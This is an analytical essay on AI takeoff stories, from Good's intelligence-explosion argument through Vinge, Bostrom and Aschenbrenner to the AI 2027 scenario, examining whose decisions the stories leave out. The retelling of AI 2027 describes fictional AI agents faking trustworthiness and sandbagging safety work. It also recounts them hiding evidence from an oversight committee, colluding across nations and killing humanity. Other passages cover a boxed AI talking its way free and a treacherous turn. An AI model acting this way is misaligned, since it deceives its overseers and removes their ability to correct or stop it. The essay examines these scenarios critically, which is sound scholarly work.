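# Stories of machine-led takeoff: what they claim, what they assume about the present, and whose decisions they leave out

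## What a takeoff story says

A takeoff story is an account of the future in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems come to drive their own improvement and soon far exceed human ability. The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Mathematicians, novelists and engineers have told such stories since the 1950s, for most of that time outside universities. The philosopher David Chalmers noted in *The Singularity* (2010) that the discussion had taken place mainly on internet forums, in popular books and at privately organized workshops. It has since become central to the AI industry. In the summer of 2026, the heads of two AI developers, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, said publicly that the moment these stories describe had arrived.

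Most of the stories rest on an argument that takes up a few lines in a paper from 1965.

### Good's argument

The statistician Irving John Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, was mostly concerned with how brains and machines might represent meaning. The argument that made the paper famous starts from a definition. An ultraintelligent machine, Good wrote, is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. From there it runs as follows:

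1. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
2. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than any person can.
3. Some of the machines it can design are better than itself.
4. Those machines can do the same in their turn, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

The first ultraintelligent machine would then be "the last invention that man need ever make." Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Later quotations often omit this condition, as Chalmers's does.

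Step 3 does not follow from step 2 alone, because a machine could be better at design than any human being and still be unable to design anything better than itself. Chalmers fills the gap by pointing out that people designed the first machine, so it is no better than the best machine people can design. Since it is a better designer than people, it can design a machine better than that, and therefore better than itself. The same reasoning, with this machine in place of the people, yields the next generation.

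### What the argument takes for granted

Chalmers rewrote the argument as three premises, so that an opponent can see which one to deny. The first is that people will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The second is that soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The third is that soon after that there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. By "soon" he meant within decades, but he allowed centuries for the first premise.

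Forecasts of when that opening premise would come true have a poor record. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. In 2010, Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. A missed date does not refute the argument, though, because the argument does not depend on when the first machine is built.

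The explosion depends on the last of the three premises, which rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers this thesis the most promising part of the argument to challenge. Intelligence may have a ceiling, or more intelligent systems may not be better designers. Returns may also diminish, so that a 10 percent gain in one generation leads to only a 5 percent gain in the next, then 2.5 percent, and so on. In that case every generation would improve on the last, but intelligence would never rise more than about 21 percent above its starting point. An explosion therefore requires both that machines improve machines and that the gains keep their size from one generation to the next.

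Some psychologists and philosophers doubt that "intelligence" names a single quantity that one can compare between a person and a program. Chalmers replies that the argument doesn't need one. It needs a capacity, such as programming, where systems with more of it are proportionately better at making systems that have it. That capacity must also correlate with other abilities that people care about, such as particular kinds of reasoning. This version is easier to test, because one can measure programming. It is also more modest, because abilities that don't correlate with the first capacity stay where they were. Chalmers thinks the capacity to do science is a better candidate for an explosion than the capacity to be happy.

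Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Even people committed to the takeoff story have become more careful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has written about the singularity since the 1990s, wrote a long analysis of the growth rates involved and called the subject "An Open Problem" in the title of its last part.

Good's steps also assume, without saying so, that somebody builds the machine, sets it to designing machines, and lets it continue. The steps describe what a machine *can* do, and they show what *will* happen only if people and machines use the capacities they have. Chalmers makes this condition explicit by adding "absent defeaters" to each premise. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. His examples are disinclination,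 disasters such as a nuclear war, and active prevention, as when people decide that a singularity would be bad and stop the research. He adds that no consideration from within AI can rule these out. Their likelihood depends on people and institutions and, later, on what the machines want.

Good was of two minds about this premise. In an earlier lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) said that a good enough machine "can be put to work" designing a better one, after which all the problems of science and technology "will be handed over to machines." He did not say who would put the machine to work or hand over the problems, and he said the outcome, utopia or extermination, would depend on how the machines handled things. Yet in the next sentence he called it important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings, which somebody would have to do. The 1965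 paper is divided in the same way. Good supposed that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later machines, but that "Man will construct" the first. He also opened the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early, a plea he would have had no reason to make if he thought it would happen regardless.

### Singularity, superintelligence and the speed of takeoff

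The word "singularity" is older than Good's paper and at first had nothing to do with intelligent machines. It comes from *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching a singularity in history "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue." Ulam was paraphrasing, and his sentence does not make clear which of them chose the word. The remark describes a trend without giving a mechanism for it, and does not mention machines that think or improve themselves.

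The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge applied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence in a 1983 magazine piece and then in a widely read 1993 essay. Vinge (2005) explained the choice in a later conference talk. In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regularity breaks down, though nothing there has to become infinite. In physics, it is a place where the rules change profoundly, so an observer on this side can know less about what lies beyond. Writers have since used the term loosely for any rapid and unpredictable technological change, and strictly for speed and intelligence going to infinity. An intermediate sense suits takeoff stories best, in which the singularity is the point after which human affairs cannot go on as before and nobody can foresee them. Most tellers expect an intelligence explosion to bring the singularity about, but the term refers to the limit on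 what people can predict and continue doing, not to the process expected to cause it.

"Superintelligence" has a more settled meaning. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect that far outdoes the most gifted people in nearly every area, from creative work in science to wisdom and dealing with others. A program that beats everyone only at chess, or even only at mathematics, is therefore not a superintelligence. The definition does not specify how the intellect works internally.

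In takeoff stories, AI usually gets from human level to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and the improved systems do the next round better. Bostrom sketched the classic form in his answer to *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), the online magazine Edge's annual question to scientists and thinkers. A "seed AI" that is easy to modify makes a smarter version of itself, which uses its greater intelligence to do the same again. If each cycle also takes less time than the one before, the process becomes an intelligence explosion, which in Bostrom's sketch is over within weeks or hours. But recursive self-improvement could also slow down with every round, as in the diminishing series above.

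The expectation that the rounds will get shorter rests partly on a separate argument about speed, which Chalmers traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose that researchers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and that the researchers are themselves programs. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Two years plus one plus a half and so on adds up to four, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four calendar years. Chalmers notes that physics rules this out. But the physical limits probably lie far above human thinking speed, and a process that stopped there would still be dramatic. The argument's weaker point is its assumption that the next doubling needs only thinking time, since a chip factory does not go up faster when its designers think faster.

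Writers disagree about how long a fast or slow takeoff lasts. In Vinge's talk, a "soft" takeoff takes years, and people may argue afterwards about when it began and ended, while a "hard" one might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning. Bostrom's scale puts slow takeoffs at decades or centuries, moderate ones at months or years, and fast ones at minutes to days. A three-year takeoff is therefore soft for Vinge but moderate for Bostrom, so a forecast of "slow takeoff" is hard to interpret unless the forecaster gives a number.

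The number also determines how much room people have to act. Vinge was hopeful about soft takeoffs but found it very difficult to be hopeful about hard ones, which he compared to avalanches and earthquakes and thought were quite possibly beyond any rational planning. Unlike those disasters, though, the three starts he imagined for a hard takeoff all involve human decisions: an innocent experiment with a side effect, a marketing coup, and the climax of a military arms race.

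### Two senses of transcension

Many takeoff stories continue past superintelligence to a point where intelligence passes beyond human or biological limits, which a few writers call transcension. Merriam-Webster defines *transcension* simply as an act, process or instance of transcending. The word is rare, and far more has been written about the idea under "transcendence." Vinge's reading list for his talk included Hans Moravec's *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* and a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil subtitled *When Humans Transcend Biology*.

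In this broad sense, transcendence means going beyond the human condition by any route, such as copying minds into computers, merging with machines or giving way to them. Science fiction had already explored most of these routes. SF Encyclopedia's *Transcendence* treats the term as a wildcard for whatever follows the singularity, which earlier minds by definition cannot know much about. It also quotes the novelist Alfred Bester's practical explanation that once a story has built to a certain climax, it has nowhere to go but the mystical. Horváth (2026), in the religion and science journal *Zygon*, also describes transhumanism, the movement for overcoming human limits through technology, as a form of religiosity that combines belief in technical prowess with hope for transcendence.

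The narrower sense comes from the futurist John Smart, president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, who set it out in *The transcension hypothesis* (*Acta Astronautica*, 2012). Smart proposes that every sufficiently advanced civilization goes inward rather than spreading through the galaxy, which is the common picture. It computes in ever smaller, denser and more efficient structures and ends in something like a black hole, which he thinks may be an ideal place for computing and learning. That would help with the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilizations in so large a universe, because they would have left.

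Smart bases this on an analogy with biology. Evolution is unpredictable, but embryos develop predictably enough that genetically identical twins grow up very much alike. If the universe develops as well as evolves, some features of its far future are fixed in advance, and transcension may be one of them. Smart offers two predictions that could be tested. The radio and television signals that leak from every young civilization should stop as it passes through its singularity, and planets with signs of life should be scarcer in an inner ring of the galaxy, where the older civilizations would have been. These predictions test the astronomical part of his argument, and neither has yet been confirmed. The Acceleration Studies Foundation itself says that science has yet to validate the processes it believes are behind accelerating change.

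### Technological determinism

Smart's hypothesis is also a clear case of technological determinism. On this view, what engineers invent next depends on what is technically possible, and hardly at all on what anyone wants. Society then adapts its laws, jobs and habits to the invention. *The transcension hypothesis* leaves little room for choice. It describes a civilization that manages to resist and stays in ordinary space as a "developmental failure," and such failures as very rare. Smart's foundation takes a gentler position, saying that "humanity doesn't fully control accelerating change" and has a great responsibility to guide it.

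Good's argument, with its unstated premise written out, is that superintelligence will follow *if* people build the machine and nobody stops the process. This is not a determinist claim, but it becomes one when a teller drops the "if", and the change is easy to miss because the other words can stay the same. Vinge's view was somewhere in between. He thought the singularity was "not at all a sure thing" and wanted people to steer toward a soft takeoff, but he also saw very good arguments that banning research is futile.

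Determinists have a serious reply, which is that people do make the decisions, but if one laboratory declines to build the machine, another will build it and the result will be the same a year later. To answer this, one has to show not only that people made the decisions, but that they could have decided otherwise and that the path would have been different if they had.

How much of a takeoff story to believe therefore depends on four questions. Do machines lead the work of improving AI, or do they carry out work that people choose and check? Does each improvement help produce another at least as large? Do present developments suggest that a takeoff is coming, or do they only look that way to someone who already expects one? And whose decisions would a takeoff depend on, from the people who pay for the machines to those who could switch them off?

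## Who acts in the stories: six texts compared

Anyone telling a takeoff story can say that researchers build the next machine, that progress brings it, or that the previous machine designs it. The choice of subject determines whether the reader meets anyone who could have acted differently. Six texts written between 1951 and 2025 handle this choice quite differently.

The oldest text is *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (1951), a lecture the mathematician Alan Turing gave to the '51 Society in Manchester. The roboticist Hans Moravec published his book *Mind Children* in 1988. Vinge (1993) wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay on where he thought the AI industry was heading. The newest text,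 *AI 2027*, is a scenario about a fictional AI company called OpenBrain, told largely month by month. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) based it on trend lines, war games and expert comments.

| Text | Who invents | What causes the next step | How superintelligence spreads | Where somebody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* | People build and teach the first machines | Machines learn from one another and do not die | They "take control"; Turing gives no route | Opponents may resist the building; nobody decides on the handover |
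| Moravec, *Mind Children* | Engineers, then machines that maintain and improve themselves | Cheaper computing, and competition between societies | Through industry, then into space | Individuals may move their minds into machines; societies have hardly any choice |
| Vinge | "Technology" and "science", then superhuman minds | Faster minds speed up progress; competition defeats bans | Perhaps through computer networks; the rest is unknowable | People choose the starting conditions |
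| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | A project's programmers, then the AI | The AI's work on itself outweighs the programmers' work | From one project to the whole world, then space | Projects and governments choose how carefully to proceed, and with whom |
| Aschenbrenner | Researchers, then automated researchers | Millions of copies do AI research | From laboratories to states and their militaries | The US government takes over the work |
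| *AI 2027* | Company staff, then a series of AI agents | The company trains each model to speed up research on the next | Company, government, economy, robot factories, space | Executives, heads of state and a committee, throughout |

Comparing the verbs in these texts can establish what an author wrote and left out, but not whether a story is true or how readers take it, since both depend on facts outside the text.

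### Who does the inventing

Turing's lecture has plenty of people in it at first. He proposes that a schoolmaster who knows nothing in detail about the machine's inner workings educate it. Then he asks his audience to assume "for the sake of argument" that intelligent machines are possible, and to consider the consequences of building them. From here on the people mostly react. Intellectuals oppose the machines because they fear for their jobs, and later work hard to understand what the machines are trying to say. Turing doesn't name anyone who causes the decisive event. He says that "once the machine thinking method had started", it would soon "outstrip our feeble powers."

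Turing's machines improve because they never die and can talk to each other to "sharpen their wits." In 1965, Good added the step of machines designing better machines. Turing called the prospect "remote" but "not astronomically remote". IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* quotes those words against later pundits who thought it was imminent.

Turing ends by saying he expects machines to take control, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. It is an odd book to cite, because the people of Erewhon decide to prevent this, which Turing leaves out. They have banned most mechanical inventions and destroyed every machine from the previous 300 years, as Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom* recounts.

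Moravec's title, *Mind Children*, similarly makes the takeover seem to need no decision, since children grow up, take over the family business and outlive their parents without anyone deciding that they should grow. His main actor is culture, which has so far needed human bodies to carry it but will be able to do without them once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. Humanity as a whole has no way to check the change before accepting it. The only person in the book with a real choice is a patient whose brain a robot surgeon copies into a computer layer by layer. The patient can press a button to compare each copied part with the original before giving up the tissue.

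Vinge relied on Moravec to estimate when computers would match the brain's raw power, and like Moravec he tends to write as if large abstractions were the ones acting. He writes that the cause of the coming change is "the imminent creation by technology of entities with greater than human intelligence." He expects those entities to drive progress, and sees no reason why "progress itself" should not create still more intelligent ones. The researchers appear only when he imagines them saying "We were just tweaking some parameters" after the machine has woken up.

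Vinge also asks what might prevent a singularity, and the obstacles he lists are all facts about nature or engineering. Machines may be unable to think. Or single neurons may compute far more than most scientists believed, in which case the computers of 1992 were ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) short of a brain rather than three. Hardware would then stop improving sometime after 2000, because nobody could automate the design work needed to continue. He considers separately whether people might stop on purpose, and rejects that possibility.

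Aschenbrenner makes the step from human-level AI to superintelligence look like arithmetic. He estimates that algorithms improve by about half an order of magnitude a year, which adds up to five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000, in ten years. His chapter on the takeoff, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, opens with the flat statement that "AI progress won't stop at human-level." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is his term for AI at about that level. He supposes that hundreds of millions of AGIs "could automate AI research" and compress those ten years of progress into one year or less.

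The "could" matters, because running a hundred million researchers takes an enormous number of chips, and somebody has to buy them and then use them for research rather than for paying customers. Aschenbrenner leaves room for that person but doesn't identify them. The online digest *Situational Awareness Summarized* drops the "could" and describes the same chapter as showing how AGI "quickly and inevitably leads to superintelligence." The original opening hedges the automation of research, but not the claim that progress will continue.

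Bostrom's book, by contrast, begins with a decision. In its opening fable, some sparrows resolve to find an owl chick and raise it as a servant. One of them asks whether they should first learn how to tame an owl, but the flock flies off to look for an egg. In the main text, the programmers continue to play a part until the crossover, when the AI begins to contribute more to its own improvement than they do. Even Bostrom's most sweeping claim about technology, that people will eventually obtain every important capability that is possible, applies only if they do not effectively stop working on it. He thinks the process may escape human control, but also that the people who start it have a great deal to decide. He spends several chapters on what projects and governments should do before the crossover, and recommends slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones.

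### Vinge's competition argument

Vinge did see that people might refuse, and he had an argument for why it would make no difference. "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will," he writes, even if every government in the world understood the threat and was terrified of it. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Every advance in automation gives an advantage to whoever has it. The advantage may be economic, military or "even artistic."
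2. The advantage is so compelling that somebody will pursue it whatever laws or customs forbid.
3. A ban therefore restrains only the people who obey it, and "merely assures that someone else will get them first."
4. So bans change who builds the machine, but not whether anyone builds it.

Vinge thinks competition would also work against safety. People could build strict rules of conduct into a superhuman machine, but he thinks rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than a machine without them, so competitors would favor the dangerous version.

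Vinge's argument is about human decisions. He considers the people who could say no and claims that enough of them will say yes. He calls the outcome "an inevitable consequence of the humans' natural competitiveness and the possibilities inherent in technology". The part about competitiveness is a claim about human behavior, which historical evidence can support or undermine.

Moravec had made much the same case five years earlier, arguing that a country that gave up technological development on its own would lose to hostile armies or more successful trading partners. He also thought that if everybody gave it up together, humanity would eventually go extinct, because it would have no defense against a plague, an asteroid or the aging sun. These dangers are a reason not to stop forever, but they don't count against a delay of fifty years.

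One of Vinge's own claims creates a difficulty for his version. He says that a superhuman machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. If that is right, building the machine first brings no advantage, and the motive in step 1 does not apply to building it. The argument can survive if the competitors do not believe him, or if nobody can tell which advance is the last safe one. The researchers who were just tweaking some parameters suggest that Vinge had the second possibility in mind. On that reading, the argument predicts that people will drift into a takeoff without ever choosing it, through many small steps that each bring an advantage, so a ban would have to stop the small steps too.

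The second difficulty is identifying the "someone else." A ban fails if a capable competitor stays outside it, but Vinge has just supposed that all governments are afraid. The competitor might be a hidden project, if the machine is small enough to hide. That was easier to imagine in 1993, when Vinge thought a large computer network might wake up, than it is for systems that need some of the largest buildings in the world. In *AI 2027*, the officials who consider an arms-control treaty start from the observation that big data centers are "hard to miss."

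Vinge argues that nobody can prevent the singularity, but that people can influence how it happens: "And yet ... we are the initiators." Even the largest avalanche starts with something small, he says, and people are free to set the initial conditions. He suggests teams of humans and computers at chess tournaments, better group software, and direct links between brains and machines. He hoped that enhancing people would be safer than building separate minds, but after going through his own list he admits that he is not sure it would be. He also says that he does not want AI research to get less money.

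### How it leaves the laboratory

The shorter texts say little about how a clever program in a laboratory comes to run anything. Turing's machines take control "at some stage." Vinge argues that nobody could keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asks the reader to imagine being a prisoner whose masters think a million times more slowly, so that a year for the prisoner is about half a minute for them. Over several such years, he argues, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free. But the escape still depends on the masters taking the advice.

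Bostrom describes a less cooperative route, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on its makers once it is strong enough to win. If it wins, it may send self-copying probes to other stars. Moravec's machines also end up in space, but they get there through industry and part on good terms with the humans who made them.

In Aschenbrenner's story, the machines spread through the state. According to the forum digest *Summary of Situational Awareness*, both the Chinese Communist Party and the US government will probably "wake up" to superintelligence in a few years and devote vast resources to winning. The United States will then nationalize AGI research, partly to keep the secrets from foreign spies and partly so that no private company becomes the most powerful body in the world. Nationalizing an industry is a decision, but "wake up" makes it sound like something that happens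 to a government. Vinge uses the same verb for computer networks, and Kokotajlo and colleagues use it in a chapter heading, "China Wakes Up", although their chapter names the man who gives the order.

### OpenBrain and the committee vote

In the scenario *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain stands in for whichever American company is ahead, and another, DeepCent, stands in for the leading Chinese company. In late 2025 OpenBrain is building the world's largest data centers. It "focuses on AIs that can speed up AI research" because it wants to beat China and its American competitors.

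Its model Agent-1 soon makes algorithmic progress 50% faster. In mid-2026 China's General Secretary, who had distrusted software companies, commits to a national effort and begins merging the country's AI research. By the end of that year, AI is doing the work of junior programmers, and 10,000 people protest in Washington.

Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's research in January 2027. OpenBrain keeps the model secret and uses it only internally for research, but Chinese spies steal it in February. The American president considers nationalizing the company, listens to advisers from the technology industry, and decides to wait. He approves cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they accomplish little. In March, two technical advances lead to Agent-3. The first lets a model carry its reasoning forward as long strings of numbers, which hold far more than written notes but can't be read by people.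 In the second, engineers use a lot of computing power to get better answers out of a model, train the next version to reach such answers with less, and repeat.

Agent-3 writes code better than any person, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. AI 2027 gives the computing budget that Aschenbrenner's summary leaves out. By June, running the copies takes 6 percent of the company's computing power, and their experiments take another 25 percent. Research goes ten times as fast as it would without AI. Most of the staff can no longer contribute usefully, although work would still slow by half if they all left. In July the company announces that it has achieved AGI and sells a cheaper version of Agent-3 to the public.

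Agent-4 follows in September. With 300,000 copies thinking at about fifty times human speed, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. People inside the project start to say "Agent-4 did this" and "Agent-4 thinks that", meaning all the copies collectively. In most takeoff stories the narrator makes machines the subject of the verbs, but in AI 2027 the characters do it, which is a sign that they are losing track of their own company.

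OpenBrain has rewarded its models mainly for success at difficult tasks and much less for honesty, which it could check only in narrow areas. Agent-4 has learned to look trustworthy without sharing the goals its makers wrote down, and it secretly plans to build a successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain uses the older Agent-3 to test Agent-4. Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves some of their safety work, as if the copies had been putting some effort into doing it badly. After learning of this and other warning signs, the human safety researchers circulate a memo asking the company to shelve Agent-4. The leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is two months behind.

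In October somebody leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas and foreign leaders demand a pause. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company executives and government officials, and the researchers ask it to stop all use of Agent-4. Their opponents answer that a slowdown would give away America's lead. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes to retrain the model, watch it more closely and carry on at almost full speed. The reader then clicks on one of two endings.

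In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Some quick fixes make the warning signs go away without removing their cause. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4, and Agent-5 keeps the committee from seeing any evidence that would alarm it. China's General Secretary, frightened by his own safety experts, offers large concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and the president nods. Officials come to depend on Agent-5's advice, and the committee gives it more and more freedom. The two countries waive regulations for robot factories. Displaced workers take well-paid jobs there following the AI's instructions, and by the end of 2028 the factories make a million robots a month. The American and Chinese AIs make a deal with each other without their owners' knowledge. In 2030, when the AIs no longer need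 people, they kill them with biological weapons and expand into space.

In the "slowdown" ending, the vote is also 6–4, but in favor of slowing down. OpenBrain cuts the shared memory that the copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, brings in outside researchers, and questions isolated copies until they contradict one another. It then shuts Agent-4 down and builds models that reason in readable English. The first, Safer-1, speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. The president forces the other American companies to sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's supply from 20 to 50 percent.

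In the slowdown ending, superintelligence arrives in April 2028, only four months later than in the race. The president is offered a compromise with China or an all-out contest and again picks the contest. The two sides' AIs eventually negotiate a treaty in which the Chinese AI betrays its own government. A bloodless coup in China follows, as does a world government under American control. People settle the solar system, and the authors leave open whether the committee that controls the AIs ever gives up its power. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a later scenario by the same team, sum up the two endings as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

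The vote makes the role of human choice clear, because two members changing their minds would turn one ending into the other. It is less clear what would change their minds. The story explains the vote to slow down by public pressure and fear of the machine, but the public is just as angry and the machine just as alarming in the race ending, because the two endings share everything up to the vote.

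The plot of AI 2027 also fits poorly with Vinge's argument that someone else would get there first, because the characters who use that argument have an alternative and turn it down. People at OpenBrain and in the White House repeatedly point out that DeepCent is only a few months behind. But the Chinese government makes tentative, unsuccessful approaches about arms control in August 2027, and it wants a mutual slowdown in both endings. Even in the race ending, then, the rival is offering to hold back. In the slowdown ending, the diplomats discuss how to check on each other, and AI 2027 describes the main obstacle as political, because neither side wants to be seen giving in.

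### What the scenario is for

*AI 2027* is explicit that it does not recommend the events it depicts. Its website states, "Our goal is predictive accuracy", and a footnote denies any hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy and expresses the hope that these events never happen. The scenario is meant to be concrete enough for others to disagree with it in detail, and for everyone to see years later who was right. It is also meant to encourage a broad conversation about how to "steer toward positive futures", which would be a pointless aim for anyone who thought the course was fixed. A note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been the authors' single most likely year for AGI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

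Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending by starting from the present and repeatedly asking themselves "what would happen next", without aiming at any particular outcome. They wrote the slowdown ending afterwards because they also wanted to show a more hopeful result, and they found it harder because they had to get there from a bad starting position. The branching vote belongs to this second stage. A writer who asks only what would happen next tends to treat people's choices as further consequences of the situation, and starts to see them as choices when asking how things might have gone better. Kokotajlo and colleagues would reply that some courses of action are more likely than others, and that a forecast should follow the likeliest. That is fair, but it means that their race ending includes a judgment about what American officials would do under pressure as well as one about machines.

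The team has since changed some of the parts that gave the committee its power. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) drops the simple shutdown of Agent-4. It also gives OpenBrain two strong American rivals only a month behind, on the grounds that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. A vote inside OpenBrain therefore matters less, since both rivals can continue whatever it decides.

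Another scenario from the team, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes what its members think people should do. In it, the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that co-author Thomas Larsen spoke of "carefully reasoned interventions" that would spread the development over many years. The grammar has changed along with the purpose. The sentence "We recommend an international deal between all major world powers" identifies both who wants the deal and who could make it.

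### How far the decisions are missing

Most of these takeoff stories include human decisions, though Turing's lecture mostly leaves them out once the machines are running. Moravec and Vinge mention the decision not to build, but argue that it would be futile or fatal. Aschenbrenner gives the largest decision to the US government but describes that decision as an awakening. Bostrom's book offers extensive advice to people who have not yet decided, and Kokotajlo and colleagues show people making decisions in nearly every chapter.

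Most of the decisions that do appear in the stories concern what to do with a powerful machine that already exists: whether to release it, whom to tell, how far to trust it. The decision to build a machine meant to improve other machines gets much less attention. Even in the most detailed of the six texts, OpenBrain's choice to concentrate on AI that speeds up AI research takes up a few lines at the end of 2025, with no committee vote or leaked memo. A group of ten does vote nearly two years later, but by then the company's own researchers can barely follow what the AI is doing.

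The people who decide are also few: executives, presidents, party leaders and one anonymous whistleblower. Investors supply money, foreign allies complain, and the public appears mainly as a net approval rating, which is −35 in July 2027. The headlines and the public's anger are the same in both endings, but the anger helps to win the vote in one, while in the other the vote is lost 6–4.

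## How the stories make the present a prehistory

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was plainly a story about the future. But two months later Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), an essay on his personal blog, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In July 2026 he went further and said on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity," according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026).

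Both sentences are about the present, but whether they are true depends mostly on what happens next. A reader who accepts them will see current events as the start of a story whose ending is already known.

### Sentences that need a later event

Historians often write such sentences, with better reason. "The Thirty Years War began in 1618" describes the events of 1618 in terms of a peace that came in 1648, so nobody in 1618 could have known it was true. In the 1960s the philosopher Arthur Danto called these "narrative sentences." As Haddock explains in *Danto's Dialectic*, they refer to at least two events at different times but describe only the earlier one.

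To show that more information would not remove the difficulty, Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler who sees everything as it happens and writes it all down. In 1618 the Chronicler records that some men in Prague threw others out of a window, but cannot record that this started a thirty-year war, however much detail about Prague the record includes. As the philosopher Paul Roth puts it, some statements that are true of a time could not be known, or even stated, at that time.

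A recent philosophy preprint, *What did Danto show?*, distinguishes two reasons for this. One is that the future is still open. The war might have ended after five years, so people in Prague could only wait to find out. The other is that people may lack the right concept. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours searching a Welsh valley for fossils and did not notice the scored rocks and moraines left by a glacier. Darwin later wrote that this evidence was no less plain than the remains of a burnt-down house. It was already there, and a new idea was enough to reveal it.

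The same preprint argues that Danto's discovery matters little in practice, because everyone knows that people have to wait to judge what is not yet settled. That is a fair description of historians, who write after the event, but it fits less well with people who call a moment historic while it is still happening.

### What "the takeoff has started" would take to be true

A takeoff has to end with AI far beyond human ability. Saying that one had started by June 2025 therefore describes that month in terms of an outcome that had not happened. If progress stalls in 2028 with AI systems that are useful but no more capable than people, historians will say that no takeoff began in 2025, however impressive that year's models were. Even an Ideal Chronicler with access to every server at OpenAI could not have known in June 2025 whether a takeoff had begun.

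Altman's metaphor has the same structure. In physics, an event horizon is the boundary beyond which nothing can ever escape. Its location depends on everything that happens afterwards, including what falls in, so a traveler cannot detect it while crossing it.

His evidence was that existing AI tools would help researchers find new insights and build better AI. He conceded that this differed from an AI system rewriting its own code without help, and called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement." The word "larval" assumes that we already know the adult form, and even a detailed description of today's tools would not by itself justify using it. A week later, Fortune (2025) reported that people on social media were hotly debating the claim, and that new research suggested he might be right.

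A good defense of Altman's sentence comes from Danto's own interest in verbs. Haddock points out that a tree can be falling even if somebody catches it before it reaches the ground, and that a woman can be writing a book she never finishes. "AI is taking off" might be true in the same way, whatever happens later. The claim would then need evidence of a process under way now, such as AI doing a growing share of AI research, and laboratories have begun to publish figures of that kind. But read this way, "AI is taking off" leaves open whether anyone will stop it, whereas "past the event horizon" means that no one can.

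Danto hoped to prove that nobody can have historical knowledge of the future. Haddock finds the proof incomplete but defends a narrower claim, that a true belief about the future is not knowledge if somebody could easily have made it false. The more easily people could delay or stop a takeoff, the more this claim applies to takeoff stories. Most of Altman's readers could not do either, but Altman is in a different position because he has a large say in what OpenAI trains.

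He also appeals to the shape of the curve, writing that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards." That is correct, but it is equally true at every point on the curve, so it can't show that the takeoff started on the date he chose. Suppose some ability doubles every year. Ten years after any given date, whether in 1995 or 2025, it is 1,024 times as great as on that date, and ten years before, it was about a thousandth as great. A change in the doubling time could mark a start, but finding one requires measurement.

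The claim of July 2026 also has Darwin's problem, because people do not agree on what they are looking for. ABC News defined the singularity as the threshold at which the technology can improve itself. Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026), published a day later, defined it as the point at which AI-driven progress outruns people's ability to predict or control it. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity* added that AI must surpass human intelligence. Somebody could accept Altman's claim on the first definition and reject it on the third. IBTimes UK noted that prediction-market traders gave an 11 percent chance that OpenAI would announce AGI by the end of the year. Khaleej Times also cited several researchers as saying that current models still depend on objectives, computing infrastructure and training methods that people create.

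Altman went on to say that a singularity would be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world," which is odd if nobody can foresee what lies past one.

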